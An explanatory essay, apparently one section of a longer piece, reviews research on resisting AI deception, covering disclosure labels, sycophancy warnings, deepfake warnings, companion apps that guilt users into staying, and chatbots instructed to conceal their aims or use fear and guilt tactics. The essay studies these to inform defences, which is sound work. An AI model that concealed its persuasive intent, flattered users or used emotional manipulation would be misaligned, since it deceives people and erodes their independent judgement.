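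Players who had seen a larger share of misleading hints during the game were better at rejecting the next one, much as inoculation theory would predict. But they also followed fewer hints overall, so the dispute over inoculation applies here too. A 2023 model prepared the hints in advance, so it could not respond to a player's doubts.

### Teaching a routine

Training may work better when it tells people what to do next than when it teaches them what a fake looks like. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, mostly because some people are always more prone to click. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that clicking and then receiving the lesson raised the chance of clicking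 again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The size of this effect depended on what the lesson page contained. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email made repeat clicking slightly more likely. Pages that urged people to report suspicious messages, or that dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, made it less likely. When the page had none of these features, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6 percentage points. When it had both the reporting message and the material on emotions, the increase was close to zero.

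People were also more likely to repeat the mistake when the next email used the same tactics. If they had learned to recognise urgency or an appeal to authority from the first email, they should have been less likely to repeat it.

This is weaker evidence than the hospital trial. The pages were not randomly assigned, there were only 17 of them, and most combined several features, so it is hard to be sure which feature produced the result. But the result fits the other evidence. An instruction to report a message stays useful when the spelling improves, and employees can follow it without being certain that anything is wrong.

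A course of this kind would teach the clerk to call back anyone who asks for a payment to a new account, using the number in the company directory. She can practise this every week on genuine requests, whereas she may hear a cloned voice only once in her career, or never. Her employer can also test her by having someone phone with a plausible request and recording whether she calls back.

She still has to follow the rule while someone who sounds like the director tells her there is no time. The real director could make that easier by attending the course and telling the staff that he expects the call.

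## Does it help to know that one is talking to an AI?

If every AI caller identified itself, employees would not need training to judge whether a caller was human. That is the hope behind disclosure rules such as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The rule makes most sense if an AI system does little harm once people know what it is. Researchers can test that assumption by giving all participants the same system and varying only what participants are told about it.

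### One chatbot, three labels

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports such a test on 1,500 UK adults in the week before Article 50 took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers told it to persuade participants with facts and evidence and not to admit that it was trying to persuade them. They presented the chat as outreach from a campaign that supported the policy.

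A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card for at least ten seconds stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The rest saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and stated that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose.

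Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

The first two figures look the same, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set limits of 3.7 points in either direction, within which they would treat the label's effect as negligible. They then tested two hypotheses: that the label reduced persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and that it increased persuasion by 3.7 points or more. Rejecting both leaves only the range in between. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the effect fits inside the limits. After allowing for differences between the policy issues, they estimated the effect at 0.06 points, with an interval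 from −1.97 to 2.08:

$$-3.7 < -1.97 < 0.06 < 2.08 < 3.7$$

The label could still have weakened the chatbot's effect slightly. The data are barely compatible with a reduction of two points, about a sixth of the shift in the unlabelled group, and not compatible with a reduction as large as the one the intent disclosure produced.

Of the participants who were shown the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But it gave them little new information, since 98% to 99% of every group, including the one with no label, said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even remembered seeing an AI label.

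#### Why the intent disclosure worked better

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the difference with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. In this model, people learn over their lives how persuaders operate. When they recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them, they ask what the speaker wants and become more likely to resist. A disclosure should therefore help when it reveals a purpose that people had missed, and do little when the purpose is already obvious or when it only names the source.

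Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions reacted much as the model predicts. They were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in the arguments, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier. But the researchers measured most of these reactions after participants gave their final opinion, so the experiment can't show that the extra scrutiny caused their opinions to shift less.

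It also can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. Everyone knew that a campaign was behind the chat, so they already had reason to think someone wanted their support. The disclosure presented the explicit aim, the quoted instructions and the order to conceal the aim together, and any of them could have made the difference. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change of mind because they didn't want to look easily led.

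The study has other limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of persuasion, on issues they chose because AI had moved opinions on them before. Participants also had to chat for at least two rounds. Disclosure might protect voters more at home, where they could read it and close the window. But voters who see it every day might stop reading it.

Halving the chatbot's influence did not necessarily benefit the participants. The chatbot had instructions to build a logical case from evidence, which is close to rational persuasion except for the hidden aim. The experiment did not compare accurate claims with misleading ones, so people may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones. Inoculation may have the same effect. Participants who saw the intent disclosure also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, and Rauchfleisch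 and Jungherr point out that a government using a chatbot to inform the public would face the same reaction.

### When people did not already know

If the AI label failed only because everyone already knew they were dealing with an AI, it should work better on people who can't tell who wrote something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tests this. In July 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

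Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many people therefore learned something new from the AI label, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it, but it made no clear difference to how persuasive the messages were. The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average, and the gap between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 2.0.

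The comparison with the human label is less clear. Among readers who believed the label they saw, the message moved people 1.8 points less under an AI's name than under a human expert's, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older readers reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label also included the word "expert", which may have given the AI more authority than a plain label would.

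Gallegos and colleagues suggest that authorship mattered so little because the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. A statistic about drug prices is just as strong or weak whether a person or an AI writes it. They expect that knowing an AI wrote a message would make it less persuasive if the appeal sounded more human. For example, "as a nurse, I have watched patients go without their medicine" loses its force once the reader learns that an AI system wrote it and not a nurse.

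### Warnings about flattery

A label can also describe how a system tends to behave. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. It was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

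One group saw no label. A second saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" throughout the chat. A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their stated likelihood of returning to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning reliably reduced people's belief that they had been in the right or made them more willing to apologise and make amends. Neither significantly changed how understood and cared for people felt.

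Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people see the system and how much it influences them, but the gap may be narrower than it sounds. The strongest warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and the interval for the second extends to a reduction of 0.20, so the warning may have had a small benefit. The evidence of little or no benefit is firmer for making amends, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than about 0.09.

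Even on the favourable reading, these warnings had far less effect than the intent disclosure in the policy experiment. This may be partly because people read that the chatbot "may" agree with them, when it had instructions to. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test a banner that quoted those instructions, which would have been a closer comparison.

Whether this knowledge helps probably also depends on the kind of influence. Someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to persuade her to support a tax can look for flaws in its argument. But if it tells her she was right to leave a friend off the guest list, she has no such argument to examine, and may not want to question what it said. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, a feeling their warnings did not remove. They add that people readily accept that others are biased but doubt that they are biased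 themselves.

### Warnings on deepfake videos

AI labels are most likely to help when the content is worthless as evidence, as a fabricated confession is. They are less likely to help with an AI-written argument, because it may still be sound.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own deepfakes so that nobody would have seen them before. In one, a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe. In the other, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. They also filmed real versions with actors. Before watching, some people read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some read that this video had been "identified and flagged" as a deepfake, and some read no warning. The table shows how many then judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

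| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribery, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped considerably, but about half of viewers still relied on a fake confession. By comparison, only about 10% relied on the bribery video to judge the official guilty when slot-machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of those who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the person guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain their judgments.

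Each figure in the table comes from a small group of 34 to 60 people. A bigger problem is that the story was fictional. Participants knew nothing else about the official, and some may have treated his confession as part of the plot they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule this out.

A larger follow-up reduces the first worry but not the second. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness accused a local politician of being the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and "likely to be false" weakened their belief that he was guilty, but they still believed it more strongly than people who had seen no video. The researchers suggest that rejecting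 the accusation leaves people without an explanation of who was driving, so they fall back on the only suspect they have. If so, a warning might work better when it comes with another explanation of what happened.

People's feelings can also persist after they stop believing what caused them. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe fake footage of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, but viewers saw the videos in an isolated experiment, not a continuing campaign.

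Mistaken warnings can also make people doubt real videos. The specific warning reduced reliance on the genuine bribery confession from 90% to 66%, so a guilty official would benefit from persuading a platform to flag a real recording. The general warning lowered belief in the official's guilt for both the fake and the real video, but did not make viewers significantly more likely to think either was a deepfake. Like the general course on AI-generated faces, it seems to have made people more doubtful without improving their judgement, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings.

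### Companions that nobody mistakes for people

Users of companion apps know that they are talking to software. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, saw early how little this knowledge can matter. The best-known version of his program imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. The ELIZA effect, named after the program, is the tendency to credit a computer with understanding or feeling because its output resembles a person's.

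Nearly everybody in the UK policy experiment recognised an unlabelled chatbot for what it was, which counts against a claim by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), that the mind is naturally inclined to infer that anything that can talk must be human. But the ELIZA effect does not depend on a mistaken inference. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) attributes it to an automatic habit of treating technology that acts like a person as a social partner, and mentions owners who mourned their robot dogs. The paper still considers it a mild form of deception when a humanlike system declares "I am just a robot", because the humanlike design keeps prompting the social reaction that the disclaimer is meant to correct.

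#### Saying goodbye

Companies can use this reaction. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Saying goodbye is a human courtesy, but it also lets the company know that it is about to lose the user's attention. The researchers used a language model to play the user in 1,200 short chats with six popular apps, each ending with a farewell. Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, replied with emotional manipulation in 37% of cases. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never replied with emotional manipulation.

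The researchers then tested the effect of these replies on 1,161 people, who knew they were chatting with an AI companion. After fifteen minutes, everyone said goodbye and could leave. People who got a friendly goodbye in reply stayed another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds, and those who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed 42.

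A minute or so is far from dependence, and manipulation may not explain all of the difference, because the friendly goodbye closed the conversation while the other messages invited a reply. The effect occurred even though participants knew the companion was an AI. But the experiment had no group that believed it was human, so it can't show whether knowing reduced the effect.

De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative message from a chatbot. Three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, as if the software might take offence. One told the pleading chatbot, "You take care of yourself too".

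The cruder appeals also produced more resistance. About a third of those who replied to the chatbot that "grabbed" their arm reacted negatively, compared with 4% of those who read that it had one more thing to say, the message that kept people longest. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, since people recognise a threat as pressure more easily than a hint that the chatbot has more to tell.

#### Do reminders help?

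Some lawmakers have responded to companion apps by requiring regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person. In an opinion paper from February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against relying on these reminders because users who seek out a chatbot already know what it is. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that the evidence does not support the intuition that remembering a chatbot isn't human would keep people from getting attached. Campos-Castillo adds that some people confide in chatbots because software will not judge them or gossip at work. For these people, a reminder might emphasize what attracts them to chatbots.

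UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that some researchers fear reminders could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. A lonely user would hear, several times an evening, that her closest confidant is not a person. This worry is plausible, but it has not been shown to be true. The same researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (MSUToday, 2026).

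The closest test is the "not human" banner in the flattery experiment. It stayed on screen throughout and changed neither how cared for people felt nor how likely they were to return. This is evidence against a large benefit or a large harm, but only for one eight-turn chat with an unfamiliar chatbot. It is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

The case for reminders is strongest for users who have forgotten, or never knew, that they are talking to an AI. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves, and felt more supported, when they believed their chatbot was a person. A reminder could make these users more careful about what they share. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts if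 companies word and time them well.

Trials suggest that companion chatbots may give the average user little comfort, so a reminder that they are AI may have little to disturb. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 new university students who spent two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using Replika for three weeks had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group. But researchers assigned the chatbot users in these trials, whereas the users at risk are those who sought out a chatbot and kept using it. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some of its users reported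 something like grief, as De Freitas and colleagues note, even though they knew that Replika was a product.

### Where identity matters

A label helps most when a message persuades because of who seems to have sent it. The clerk obeys the caller because she thinks he is the finance director. If her phone displayed a warning that the voice was synthetic, and she believed it, she would have good reason not to pay. None of these experiments tested a fraudulent payment, and the deepfake results suggest that some clerks might not act on the warning. But deciding whether to follow an order is simpler than deciding whether a stranger took a bribe.

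By the same reasoning, if a label exposed all fifty accounts in a campaign as AI, readers would stop counting them as fifty people, but any good argument in the posts would probably persuade them as much as before. A label would also do little against a sales chatbot's appeal to fear or an AI companion's plea for the user to stay.

Disclosing a chatbot's intent tells users more than disclosing that it is an AI, but someone has to know the intent and state it truthfully. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had written them. They recognise that a real campaign could misreport its aims, and argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit. Even an honest company may have nothing useful to quote. A chatbot can learn to flatter during training, without anyone instructing it to, because users rate flattering answers highly. Its instructions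 might ask only for a warm and supportive friend, so a user who read them all would still not learn why it always takes her side.

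## Can careful thinking withstand a more persuasive AI?

A person who knows that she is talking to an AI system, and even knows its goal, still has to judge its claims. She can check them, look for what they leave out and take her time before deciding. People have long protected themselves from salesmen and campaigners this way. It may work less well against AI systems, which can now argue more persuasively than skilled humans, at least in writing.

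### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The paper came out in June 2026, and a later revision added a follow-up survey.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

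The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

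The debaters had several advantages. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies everyone argued about, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, and the highest estimate for any human was still four points below the AI average.

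The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who spoke to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and people who spoke to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

#### Volume of claims

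The AI systems' messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the extra length and speed let the AI fit more checkable factual claims into each conversation, and that the number of claims persuaded people.

The second experiment limited some of the AI systems to about the debaters' writing speed and length, which cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The opponents were 43 of the original debaters, who had since spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching led the debaters to make about 54% more claims, but it raised their persuasive effect by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The unrestricted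 AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The restricted AI tied with them (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims statistically explained 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. This is weaker evidence than the results of the speed limit, which the researchers imposed at random. But the speed limit changed the length of messages, the delay between them and the number of claims all at once, so we can't tell from it whether the number of claims made the difference.

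It isn't clear that careful thinking should resist an AI that persuades by making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that many claims may persuade because each adds some weight, because a longer list is more likely to contain the argument a particular reader cares about, or because readers take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is plainly a mistake. Someone who changes her mind because she has read more true and relevant facts has reasoned well.

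False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. An automated system checked the persuaders' claims, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Any mistakes by the automated checker would weaken the correlation, so participants may have noticed a little more than this figure suggests. But they also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

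All of these conversations were in writing. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI system on a phone call has to slow down to human speed. A caller imitating the finance director's voice therefore couldn't overwhelm the clerk with facts, and would have to rely on the director's rank and the deadline.

### Testing manipulation directly

Unlike Hackenburg's group, which asked its AI systems to inform people, researchers at Google DeepMind asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to change participants' minds about a public policy, how to split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements to prefer.

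The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. In one, the AI had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, the AI had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone. The third group had no AI and read cards that favoured one side. The table shows the share of people who switched to the side the AI or cards promoted, among those who started on the other side.

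| Topic | Cards, no AI | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI had its largest effect in finance, where it also changed people's behavior. About 60% of people who talked to it staked bonus money on their investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. On public policy, it got more people to sign a petition but did not significantly increase donations. On health, it changed neither of the actions the researchers measured.

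The AI looked weaker on health partly because the cards it was compared with looked like reviews from ordinary users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training. In finance, some people may have changed their minds because a conversation explained the funds better than six cards could. These results therefore don't show that people think more carefully about their health than about their money. The comparison with cards shows only that talking to the AI had more influence than reading a short biased text.

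#### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

In the policy studies, the researchers used another language model to check the AI's replies for manipulative tactics. It found them in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at similar rates, 49% and 46%, and the difference was not significant.

One explanation is that most of the persuasion came from the arguments, which both versions used. Another is that some tactics backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and an AI may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. The model that counted the tactics was also unreliable in difficult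 cases, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time.

Manipulative tactics did help on health, where the AI told to use them did significantly better, by 55% to 41%. But learning to recognise guilt trips and scare stories would not necessarily keep a person safe, because in the policy studies an AI that seldom used them was still much more persuasive than the cards.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which had no human participants, found instead that emotional blackmail had the strongest link with a user's loss of independent judgement. The language model GPT-4o played the user and also scored the conversations. The DeepMind results are a better guide to how people respond to guilt, although King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside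 it.

### The argument for a ceiling

Some people conclude that care and training can protect people only up to a fixed limit, however much AI systems improve. They argue that people trust by default, have limited attention, face a system that can adjust to every reaction, and may not notice that it has manipulated them. The evidence for some of these premises is stronger than for others.

#### Trust by default

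The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory to explain why people are so easily fooled. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he explains that people normally believe what others tell them and don't consider that it might be a lie unless something triggers suspicion. He considers this useful, because communication could not function if people doubted everything and because most people are honest most of the time. But it also means that people usually believe liars.

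In experiments, people lean towards believing statements even when they know that some are lies. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found that people correctly judged 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, or 54% overall.

This is people's starting point. It is a ceiling only if they can't do better once something has made them suspicious, and researchers disagree about that. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people who had been made distrustful judged both lies and truths less accurately. In their earlier paper, they attributed this partly to people thinking harder about false signs of lying. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, replies that such signs are mostly uninformative, so relying on them should not make people less accurate than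 chance. He argues that deliberate thought improves accuracy when a message's content contains evidence about whether it is true.

If Levine is right, the clerk may gain a lot by asking herself whether the company has a deal closing today, but she gains little by thinking harder about how the caller sounds.

*Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with a rival explanation of why people trust, the adaptive lie detector account. In this account, people use whatever evidence they have and otherwise guess that a statement is true because most statements are. If this account is right, learning that AI deception is common should make people less trusting of everyone, including honest speakers.

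#### Limited attention

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence for this premise. If an AI makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, the typical length in their studies, the reader has about 23 seconds per claim, including the time she needs to write her replies. She can't check them all, and the AI can easily add more.

But she may not have to check them all. Suppose that one claim in five is false and that she checks five at random. The chance that she finds at least one false claim is

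$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

This figure hardly changes if the AI makes 370 claims instead of 37. If finding one falsehood makes her distrust the rest, a few checks give her considerable protection for a small, fixed effort. The method fails if the claims are all true but chosen to favour one side. She also has to pause and look things up, and the near-zero correlation between false claims and suspicion suggests that people seldom do this unless prompted.

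She could also ask for shorter answers, which might remove the AI's lead over human experts but not its influence. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who moved opinion by almost ten points.

#### Adjusting to each reaction

A conversational system can respond to what a person says, but it is less clear that this makes it much more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting studies of personalisation. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile persuaded better than generic ones, while an earlier large study by Hackenburg's group found only small effects. The number of claims AI makes also explains much of its persuasive advantage over humans, which leaves less for adaptation to explain.

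Neither group isolated the AI's ability to change its approach after an objection, which is the ability that matters most for the argument. Researchers could isolate it by comparing an AI that reads each reply with one that sends an equally long series of prewritten messages.

#### Failing to notice

People seem to be poor at noticing when an AI is working against them. In the DeepMind policy studies, participants rated the AI's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it was instructed to manipulate them and 4.25 when it was not. They rated its balance and objectivity at 3.50 and 3.70 respectively, although both versions were instructed to promote one side. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether they felt manipulated, so some may have noticed and still found the conversation helpful.

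This premise limits what people can do alone more than what they can do with help. In the label experiments, for example, disclosing the chatbot's instructions halved the chatbot's effect on opinion.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

The strongest evidence against a powerful and lasting influence comes from the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. 2,782 participants in the three opinion experiments rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no increase in giving to the charity four and a half months later among people who had spoken to the AI, compared with the control group.

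Effects fade less in studies with shorter follow-ups. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI made people more modest about their own knowledge, on average, than a control conversation did. The difference among the 400 participants was just as large two weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect after two weeks, though with only about 50 participants.

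*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a study of medical care, found that patients who had temporary access to a chatbot still differed from other patients in the diagnostic tests they received three to six months later. They may have kept using other AI tools, or that one experience may have changed what they asked their doctors for.

Fading also helps only if the decision can wait. The fraud works if the clerk believes the caller for just a few minutes, and her doubts the next morning won't bring the money back. The people who gave away part of their bonus did not get it back when their enthusiasm faded. But an effect on political opinion that mostly disappears within months matters little unless the conversation happens shortly before the vote or somebody repeats it.

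Little is known about repeated conversations, which distinguish a companion app from a single conversation with a stranger. They might sustain or strengthen the effect, but people might also tire of them. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data that could help answer this, from people who discussed the same topic with an AI in repeated sessions over four weeks.

The experiments also gave the AI an attentive audience. Participants earned about £12 an hour, had agreed to take part, and typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation. At home, most people would not read a stranger's 294-word message about rail policy, let alone six. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reach of online content varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reaching more people can matter more than persuading each person more effectively. Login and verification systems may also keep AI systems from reaching their intended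 audience.

The AI often failed to persuade even an attentive audience, and none of these studies found anything close to irresistible persuasion. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, so about half still did not support it. The donation experiment involved only one pound. The persuaders were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts.

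### A ceiling or a disadvantage?

These results show that people are at a disadvantage against persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the persuaders but not the listeners, so it would take a different kind of experiment to show that there is a limit to how well people can resist.

Researchers could give some listeners no help, others time to think, others a reliable source to consult, and others several hours of practice with feedback. An AI would then try to convince all of them of some false claims and some true ones. The researchers would need to measure how often listeners accepted each kind of claim, because listeners with better judgement would reject more of the false claims, while listeners who were only more suspicious would reject more of both.

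If each additional kind of help made the false claims less persuasive without weakening the true ones, people would be at a disadvantage that better preparation would reduce. If false claims kept moving people by, say, eight points however much help they had, that would be evidence of a limit on how well people can resist that particular AI. Repeating the experiment with more capable models would show whether the remaining effect grows as AI improves, as the full version of the argument predicts.

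In the closest existing evidence, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who already knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge seems to have helped a little, so this looks more like a disadvantage that people can reduce than a fixed limit. But the figures only compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much the better-informed participants changed their views in total. Those participants may also have differed from the others in ways that no course could teach.

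The answer would change which defences are worth funding. If people can keep getting better at resisting persuasion, practice and fact-checking tools deserve more money. If they can't, protection has to come from limiting what AI systems may say or reducing people's contact with them, which is one argument for withdrawal.

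## Can software recognise an imitation?

Software might do some of the judging that people do badly. The director's rank and the one-hour deadline put pressure on the clerk, but they don't affect a program that analyses the voice. Engineers have developed four techniques. Detectors look for traces that AI generation leaves in a recording, picture or text. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator puts into its output so that software can later recognise that output. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that lists the file's origin and edits. In a live test, one person on a call asks the other to do something that face or voice software handles badly.

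The techniques depend on different people's cooperation, and a check that finds nothing means something different in each case.

| Technique | Whose cooperation it needs | What it means if the check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nobody's | The item resembles the real ones the detector was trained on |
| Watermark | The generator's maker, and a user who leaves the mark in place | The item has no mark that this particular tool can read |
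| Provenance record | The maker of the camera or software, and every site that passes the file on | Very little, because most genuine files have no record either |
| Live test | The caller's, during the call | The caller is real, or the software coped |

### Detectors

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort items into groups. To build one for voices, developers collect thousands of recordings labelled real or artificial and cut them into short segments. A neural network gives each segment a score, and training adjusts the network until artificial segments score higher than real ones. The developers choose a threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real voices.

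A detector can learn to rely on any difference between the real and fake recordings it is trained on, even one that has nothing to do with AI. In 2021 Nicolas Müller and colleagues examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection for testing voice detectors, and found that the real recordings tended to begin and end with longer silences. A classifier that measured only the opening silence was correct up to 85% of the time. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in deepfake detection to shortcut learning.

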